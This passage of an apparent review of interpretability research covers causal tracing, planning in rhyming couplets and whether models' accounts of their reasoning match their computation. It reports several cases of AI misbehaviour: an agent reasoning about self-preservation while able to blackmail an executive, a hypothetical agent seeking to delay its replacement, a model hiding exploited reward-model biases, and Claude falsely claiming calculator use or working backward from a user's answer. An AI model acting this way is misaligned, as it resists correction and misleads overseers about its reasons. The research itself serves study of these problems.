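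The features can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only 20,400 had a close match in the second run. Most of the matched features closely resembled individual neurons in the original network. A feature for "the copy will be incomplete" would be poor evidence that the agent had made that prediction if the feature disappeared when researchers retrained the transcoder.

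Graphs built from neurons avoid this problem, because the neurons are part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work by Arora and colleagues showing that neuron circuits can sometimes be as compact and faithful as those built from learned features. In their own tests, a replacement model that kept only the most active neurons matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, after some training of a simple correction to its output. But neurons were much worse at representing specific two-word phrases, and their attribution graphs had lower replacement scores than those from one widely used set of transcoders. Neuron graphs are a useful check on transcoder graphs, but they can miss narrow concepts that may matter for recognising stored text.

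### More than one explanation can fit

Even perfect measurements may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to decide whether two inputs differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that could each solve the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps.

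The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested these with *interchange interventions*, patching in activations from a run on another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

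Larger networks had many more explanations. Networks that had to perform several tasks at once had fewer, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Language models are very large and perform many tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would need to show why the problem goes away.

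Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens when researchers can use any reversible function $\phi$ to translate a layer's activations into the variables of an algorithm. To change a variable, they translate the activations, replace the part that stands for that variable with its value from another run, and translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with one part replaced from}\ \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big).$$

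"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on $\phi$, the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying which of two people receives something in a sentence, even though the models couldn't do the task. A sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can compute the algorithm itself, much as an overly complex probe can compute the property it is meant to detect.

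With an unrestricted translation, researchers could find either a plan or a habit in the database agent, depending on which they expected. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if $\phi$ has to be linear, but there is evidence that models encode some concepts in non-linear ways. Attribution graphs rely on linear directions, so this theorem doesn't make them meaningless. Méloux and colleagues raise a more direct concern, because they found competing explanations without such flexible translations.

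An explanation that only predicts and controls behaviour may be enough for an operator who wants to stop the agent from asking for delays. It isn't enough to show whether the request came from a plan if a plan and a habit both fit the results of the interventions researchers have tried. Researchers would then need a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

### Steering into unnatural states

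Strong steering can create the connection that researchers are trying to detect. Suppose a feature for "ask for a delay" activates only when its input exceeds 4, and its only input is an "unfinished" feature, each unit of which adds 0.5. In ordinary logs, "unfinished" never exceeds 5, so it adds at most 2.5 and the request feature stays off. Steering "unfinished" up to 10 would add 5 and switch the request feature on. The agent would then ask for a delay, apparently because it had predicted an incomplete copy, although this connection never produces a request in normal use.

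Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about this risk. Critics warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" that the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations could still be used to predict and control behaviour. For the database agent, activating a dormant pathway would make a habit look like outcome planning.

Turning features down can also put the model in unnatural states. In the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues used negative feature values, which never occur in an ordinary run. Even so, general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce an answer as specific as "Sacramento".

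Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which can make a connection look stronger than it typically is. They also found that, one layer after an intervention, its effects in their local replacement model and in the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A long chain from the 17:00 notice to the request would therefore be harder to confirm than a single link.

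Researchers could reduce these problems by choosing the layer and strength on one set of logs, testing them on another, and keeping each feature within the range it reaches in ordinary use. Patching in a value from a real log would help keep the feature in that range, but the combination of old and new activations could still be unnatural.

### Successful graphs and independent checks

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The published examples are therefore a selected group, though the other graphs weren't necessarily wrong. If researchers find a clear chain of steps more satisfying than many small contributions, those examples will make models look more orderly than they usually are. A team that traced twenty versions of the database agent's log and published only the five clearest graphs could easily overstate how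 often the agent plans, so it would be better to report all twenty.

Agreement between methods can make a single graph more credible, especially if the methods have different weaknesses. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied features that track position within a line of text, which other researchers had used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such transcoder features closely followed the activity of a single neuron, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the transcoder.

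Two methods can also agree because they share a fault. Cross-layer and per-layer graphs usually both freeze attention, so neither would show a comparison of the two clock times that affected only which tokens the agent attended to. Patching activations from a run on one log into a run on another, in the original model, lets later attention layers respond to the change, so it could reveal the effect of that comparison.

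## What experiments have found about planning ahead in text

Much of the causal evidence on planning in language models comes from rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so researchers know where a planned word would appear and roughly what it could be. A model could choose the rhyme before it starts the second line and write towards it, or it could write a sensible line and find a rhyme only at the end.

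### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the attribution graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and the subject combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

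To test the graph, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, trying this at each token position in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit". The "rabbit" features therefore helped cause both the final word and the words leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires of a planned word.

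Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". In one published example, the model ended its line with "hare" after they injected "rabbit", so the injected feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

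The injection experiments show that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers have injected, but they don't show how often it chooses such a word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

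### Improvisation in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but no feature met their criteria for planning. The model's computation for "habit" included features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, which fit "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the final token, and suppressing them earlier didn't change the words before "habit".

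This null result depends on the features available. The experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do, with about 16,000 features per layer. If none of those features represented a planned "habit", the model would have appeared to improvise.

The same model did seem to plan in some coding tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that the model could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, giving neither label to the other 36. One problem asks for a list of pairs sorted by the second entry in each pair, which the code has to specify as entry "1" because Python counts from zero. Eight tokens before writing that "1", the model writes a comma to make room for the extra instruction. When the researchers subtracted a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the code no longer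 sorted by the right entry.

The early feature clearly influenced the comma, but it is less clear that "1" was its target, because closing the bracket would have removed anything that followed. A feature meaning "another instruction is coming" could have had the same effect.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, which hasn't had instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it had features for the correct later token, "2", and for a minus sign that led to the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. This suggests that instruction tuning helped the model choose between plans it could already form, although 13 problems is a small sample.

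### Steering a single token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues developed a cheaper test that doesn't need a transcoder. For each of ten families of rhymes, they collected first lines of couplets and averaged a model's activations at the end of the line. The difference between two averages gave them a steering direction. To turn rhymes with "sick" into rhymes with "pain", for example, they used

$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}\big),$$

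where each $\bar{h}$ is an average over 85 lines. They added $v$ at just one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line.

The researchers tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where steering worked best. All but two of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Those two were already poor at rhyming.

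Steering often changed the words leading up to the rhyme too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues measured this with their regeneration test, in which the model sees only the second line, without its last word. In every model, unsteered lines led back to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new family at similar rates.

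They found the same pattern in question answering. Each question suggested one noun from a pair that takes different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". Steering the model at the end of the question changed the noun it gave and shifted its choice between "a" and "an", which comes before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, and they conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters.

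The rhyming result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Any model has to get the rhyme from the last word, whether or not it plans. If steering makes a model treat "brick" as a word that rhymes with "pain", the model will produce the new rhyme even if it attends to that word only when it reaches the end of its own line.

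The regeneration results are better evidence of planning, because the other words in the line had adapted to the rhyme. But they don't show how early the adaptation began. In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads contributed substantially to the next word at only a few positions, usually near the end of the line.

### Looking one word ahead

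Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a much shorter plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the "accountant" prompt and others like it. The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

The mid-sized models seemed to have part of the mechanism. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models failed, they had far fewer active features for the upcoming noun than when they succeeded, which may be why boosting those features helped.

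One objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" wouldn't require a plan. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word should be "is", because the number that follows will be 1, and "is 1" is much less likely to be stored as a single word. They found planning features for these sentences too. Some smaller models could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a model can compute what comes later without using it to choose the verb.

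### Forward but not backward planning in couplets

The same Qwen models planned much less when they wrote poetry. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of them. In the larger models, attribution graphs showed a way to rhyme without choosing the word in advance. The model began the second line with little sign of a planned ending. As it approached the end, features for "near the end of a line" made it attend back to the first line and bring forward the sound it had to match.

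Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and boosting those from a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme around 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning because a representation from before the second line affected how that line ended.

Backward planning would also require the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme better than the original line does. In the test, the last word was removed from both versions, and the model finished each one while still being steered towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either version, so although steering had changed the words in the line, those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

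Some graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used features like these to steer models that were continuing children's stories, the models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. Only a few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the context to fit it. But the proportion of such outputs grew with model size, so larger models may be better at planning short phrases.

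### Where models get the rhyme from

Ma and Rui studied where language models store information about a coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line. On ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away, probes at the line break did far better.

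The line break was more informative in larger models. Ma and Rui compared the accuracy of probes on the line break and on the next token at each layer. In Gemma 3, the line break's largest advantage at any layer was 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The largest Qwen and Llama models also showed a clear advantage at the line break, but most of the smaller ones did not.

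Ma and Rui patched activations between first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". When they patched activations at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%) rhymed with the word ending the other line.

In the other 13 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had little or no effect, even where probes had detected the rhyme there. Patching the rhyme word itself usually changed the rhyme. In one example, patching "fright" with activations from "fear" made a model continue "and hoped that" with "someone would appear".

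Gemma 3 27B seems to move information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break as it goes through its layers. In early layers, only patching the rhyme word changed the ending. Around layer 30, that effect fell sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which by themselves could redirect 57% of completions. The patching results come from only five pairs of lines, which is why the interval is so wide.

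Jacopin (2026) shows in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* how easily researchers can misread an effect like this. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B had to supply the last word of a poem ending "And found a hidden passage". Injecting a feature for "around" had almost no effect at any position before the final token of the prompt, where it raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457.

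The paper's first version called this final token the planning site and presented the result as a replication of Lindsey and colleagues' finding. But only the rhyme word was left to write at that point, and boosting a word just before it appears would also work on a model that doesn't plan ahead. In a revision, Jacopin reports that the same intervention has no effect at the line break, which agrees with Nainani and colleagues' couplet result for another version of the same model.

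### Why the studies seem to disagree

The five main studies used different models, intervened in different places and tested different things.

| Study | Models | Where they changed activations | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Injected word ended the line in 70% of 25 poems | Changed to suit the planned word |
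| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Positions with features for a later word | Only at the final token | None found |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line, or line break | New rhyme about as common as normal rhymes | Led to the new rhyme more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in 8B and 14B | Changed, but didn't make the new rhyme easier |
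| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line, and line break | At the line break, strong only in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |

Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui in large part over what to call planning. Both found that the end of a model's line usually depends on the last word of the previous line, and that Gemma 3 27B also relies on the line break. Maar and colleagues treat a successful change at either position as forward planning. Ma and Rui interpret dependence on the last word as the model referring back to that word while it writes, which doesn't require it to have chosen an ending earlier.

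The tests of backward planning also differ in strictness. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to the right rhyme more often than chance. A model could pass by preparing only its last few words, since "in the" already makes "night" fairly likely. Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter test by checking whether a steered line leads to its new rhyme better than the original line does. A model that prepares only a final phrase could therefore do well on Maar and colleagues' regeneration test but show little backward planning on Hanna and Ameisen's.

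Model size affects planning, but it can't fully explain the differences between models. Planning for "an" became reliable in the largest Qwen model that Hanna and Ameisen studied. Instruction-tuned models also generally scored higher on Maar and colleagues' measures. But Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B and doesn't use the line break in the same way. Gemma's design or training may be responsible, but Ma and Rui leave this open.

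A method may also miss a plan that another can detect. Jacopin tried to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with six methods that don't use sparse features, including steering along average differences, and all six failed. The revised paper limits its conclusion to those six methods and cites Maar and colleagues, whose steering worked widely.

The results suggest that many models can prepare a word or a short phrase, while planning a whole line is less common. Haiku is the best example of a model that does this, but the detailed evidence comes from only a few poems, and outside researchers can't inspect the model.

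### Larger models and written reasoning

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* revisits the carrot couplet in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tool translates activations into plain sentences, which indicate that the model represents "rabbit" as an ending before it reaches the end of the line. This suggests that early rhyme representations weren't unique to Haiku. As with a probe, though, confirming that the model used them would require an intervention.

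Reinforcement learning might encourage longer plans than pretraining does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in pretraining, the model always gets the correct earlier words, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model continues from there.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in written reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B, which writes out long reasoning, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with reinforcement learning on the study's 12 tasks. They used probes to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. On this task, the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit,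 then rose above 90%.

On easier tasks, activations from the start of the reasoning sometimes roughly indicated the answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching and conclude that the models mostly work from one step to the next, without a precise plan for the whole argument. In the digit task, even training on the task didn't produce an early answer.

A model can plan a method without knowing its result. Someone who decides to count the digits in a number has a plan before they know whether the total is odd or even. Probing for the answer can show when the model has computed it, but the model may have chosen its method much earlier.

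### What carries over to the database agent

The experiments make it plausible that the database agent chooses some words before it writes them. Suppose it is about to write "I would like to request an extension". Researchers could steer it from "extension" towards "delay" just before it writes the article. If "an" also changed to "a", the agent would have been planning that noun phrase. They could also intervene at the line break before the message and see whether the whole sentence changed to suit the new word. Gemma 3 27B might respond to that intervention while Llama 3.1 70B did not, so researchers couldn't assume that a result for one agent holds for another.

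None of this would explain why the agent asks for more time. "Rabbit" is a good target because it rhymes and suits a line about a carrot, whatever effect the poem has on its reader. Lindsey and colleagues could change the ending by changing the rhyme scheme, so the choice depends on a kind of goal, but that goal concerns only the text itself. "Delay" serves the agent's goal only if the operator reads the message and postpones the replacement. To test for outcome planning, researchers would have to change what the agent expects the operator to do and see whether the agent still makes the request.

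Outcome planning also requires alternatives. Haiku represented two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports related evidence from path-finding tasks with more than one correct route. The computation over the prompt carried more information about a correct route that the model didn't take than about an unrelated decoy. With standard next-token training, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths but only 1.45 on long ones. These figures don't show that the model compared the routes before choosing one.

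The distances tested were also very short, with the rhymes and the sorting instruction coming about eight tokens after the point where researchers looked for a plan. The database agent might have to ask for a delay, wait for a reply, check the copy and look for another option if the operator refuses. It could track this plan in its written reasoning, but the couplet experiments don't show that it could hold the plan in its activations alone.

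Rhymes, articles and short programs are common in training data. Hanna and Ameisen chose their simple tasks partly for that reason, and they expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried rhymes contributed little to question answering. An agent might therefore plan rhymes well without having a comparable mechanism for planning how to respond to being replaced.

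A planned word can come from memory. Carrots and rabbits appear together in many texts, so Haiku may have recalled "rabbit" and then used it to plan the line. Similarly, the database agent might take "delay" from a schema and then write text that leads to it.

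## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning matches what it computed

An operator could ask the database agent why it requested a delay, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Both are much easier than tracing an attribution graph, but they help only if the agent's account matches what the network computed. In one of the clearest cases researchers have traced, a model's account did not match its computation.

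### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how it produced "95". Two paths in the attribution graph ran in parallel:

- An approximate path led from features for adding something near 57, through a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, to a feature for sums near 92.
- An exact path dealt only with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 fed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

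The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer, although neither does so alone.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced "95" in this conversation and found the same features, so Haiku hadn't switched methods. Haiku was right that the final 5 comes from the 6 and the 9, but in the graph, the size of the sum comes from the approximate path and not from a carried 1.

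Lindsey and colleagues think a model's explanation of addition can differ from its computation because it learns to explain and to add separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it develops the circuits for adding during training without anyone describing those circuits to it. If so, Haiku gave a standard explanation with the digits filled in. However, the researchers traced only how Haiku computed the answer, so this account of where the explanation came from is a guess.

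The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also affects predictions in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. In one academic citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal's volumes counted from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. If someone had asked the model where the year came from, its answer could plausibly have been that it remembered the reference.

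The database agent could give a similarly unreliable account. It might say it had compared 17:00 with 18:00 even if a habit had produced the request, because people usually justify such requests that way.

### Steps performed, made up or worked backwards

Written reasoning comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be part of the computation than an explanation given afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples from Haiku in which the written steps related differently to the answer.

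One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku computed the square root of 64 to get its answer, so the model had performed the step it wrote down.

Another prompt required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign that it had calculated the cosine. It was probably guessing. The researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed, such as a bias towards values near 1 or −1, which are the most common cosines.

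In the last example, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number traced back to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8). Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer, although its written reasoning presented the cosine as a step toward that answer.

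Interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested, a simpler test that needs no access to activations. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

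The backward example is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, because a representation of the final number influenced what the model wrote before reaching it. A model can therefore plan a passage and misrepresent its reasons in that same passage.

The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

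Continuation reasoning could go wrong in the same ways. The database agent may really have compared the two times before it wrote its reasons for a delay. If it also says it checked the transfer speed, the operator can search the log for the command and may find that the agent never ran one. Or the agent may have settled on the request first, prompted by a schema or by a line in the notice that offers a delay, and then written reasons to support it. An operator could test this by changing the offer to an early handover and seeing whether the agent now finds reasons for that. Reasons worked out backwards can still be good ones, because the copy will be incomplete at 17:00 either way.

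Training can also teach a model to omit its real reasons. The model trained to exploit the biases of reward models was also penalized for mentioning them, and it did not disclose them when asked. Yet one feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues checked, whatever the topic. The model often added an unrequested verse about the task after a poem, and suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

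### How far written reasoning drives the answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for cases where an instruction-tuned model's answer was already determined before it wrote any reasoning. They trained linear probes on the models' activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, so given one example of each answer, a probe would rank them correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering the activations along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and for most models and datasets it did so far more often than equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

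Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task gave nearly the opposite result, because there was no early answer to find. The difficulty of the questions may explain much of the difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning, and a test that forces the model to answer at once. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could predict the model's answer. On GPQA-D, a set of harder science questions, all three started less accurate and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

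*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests whether models use their reasoning by cutting it short. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the full reasoning, $z_n$ its opening part and $y$ the final answer. A model that decided in advance should give

$$\pi(y \mid x, z_n) \approx \pi(y \mid x, z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. In nearly all the models, the probability instead rose as more of the reasoning became available, and the paper concludes that they were using it. But written reasoning often states its answer before it ends. A model that had leaned towards an answer from the beginning could still become more confident after reading it on the page.

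Comparing two clock times is more like an easy exam question than a hard one, so the database agent may well choose its request before it writes its reasons. Choosing early wouldn't make the request a habit, because those reasons could still be accurate.

*Thought Branches* (2025) studies an agent's written reasoning about its own continuation in scenarios where it can blackmail an executive. It repeatedly resamples the reasoning to see whether a given kind of sentence comes back and whether the final decision changes without it. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing within about one to four rounds of resampling. Their effect on the decision was tiny, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no change. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The paper suggests that the self-preservation sentences work more as rationalisations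 than as causes.

This is a good reason not to treat such a sentence as an agent's motive for acting. It is weaker evidence that the threat to the agent played no part, because the model could have represented that threat while reading its emails, and rewriting a sentence wouldn't remove the representation.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Some of a model's statements about itself may still draw on information that an outside observer lacks. Researchers call this *privileged access*. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second model had been trained on the first one's behaviour.

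*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study from October 2025, describes a reply by Song and colleagues. They argue that models predict any similar model well, and that a model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found no further advantage for models predicting themselves.

Barez and colleagues cite another negative result: models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'. Temperature controls how randomly the surrounding software draws each token. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model could infer its temperature only from the text it has already produced. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that models lack access to their own activations.

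By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from a model of a different family that had given the same answers. This was true even of Gemma 3, the only family in the study that doesn't write out reasoning first. But the study didn't test explanations from other models in the same family, so it doesn't show whether those would have helped as much.

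A model can also predict its own behavior without examining its computation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' results fit a model that simulates its own forward pass. If an operator asks the database agent what it would do about a replacement notice, the description might trigger the same habit as a real notice. The agent would then correctly predict that it would ask for a delay, without having access to the reason.

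The Anthropic study also cites work by Laine and colleagues in which several models were fairly good at predicting their own outputs. But when two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, the models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

Training can improve this kind of report. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues note that such reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. In that case, even an accurate report would be a kind of recall.

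### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its current internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the model reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes such a test. The researchers recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations during a new conversation. They told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

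Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. None of Anthropic's production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agree. However, success depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

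In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its usable responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, with no false reports in the control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When the injection stopped before the model began its reply, the model named the concept much less often, which suggests that the injection had been putting the word into its answers.

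In the controls, Qwen also generated claims that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one of the settings where detection looked most convincing. These claims were less frequent than its reports of injections, so Lederman and Mahowald still consider the detection real. They conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. An agent facing replacement might likewise detect something unusual and describe it as worry about being shut down, because that is a familiar thing for a machine in its position to say.

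Singh and colleagues doubt that even detecting an injection involves monitoring the model's own state. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell injection from prompt manipulation. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain both results.

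*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models, including Gemma 3 27B, detect an injection. Features soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No". This mechanism is more complicated than a bias towards "yes", but it is still consistent with a detector of unusual activity. The base version of Gemma couldn't detect injections and reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

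In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse responses. A model's reports also depend on what training taught it to deny. Removing a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false reports from 0% to 7.3%.

In another experiment in the Anthropic study, researchers inserted "bread" as Opus 4.1's response to an unrelated sentence and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. When the researchers also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the response, it replied that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the response did not have a similar effect. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, but those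 activations couldn't have supplied the reason it gave. The database agent might likewise be right that it meant to ask for a delay but wrong about why.

In the studies that *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reviews, models also had only modest success at noticing changes to their written reasoning. The paper adds that yes-or-no questions about tampering can give misleading results because models tend to answer "yes".

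### Training a model to explain itself

Training might help models that don't explain their computations well by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to predict the results of experiments on the original. In one task, the copy predicted what the original would output after activation patching. In the other, the original answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the copy predicted how removing the hint would change the answer. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

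| Model making the prediction | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Hints changed about half the answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Training made a large difference, and Qwen learned to predict itself better than Llama did. Similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained may again be part of the reason. The older Llama 3 8B described features inside Llama 3.1 8B as well as a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B did.

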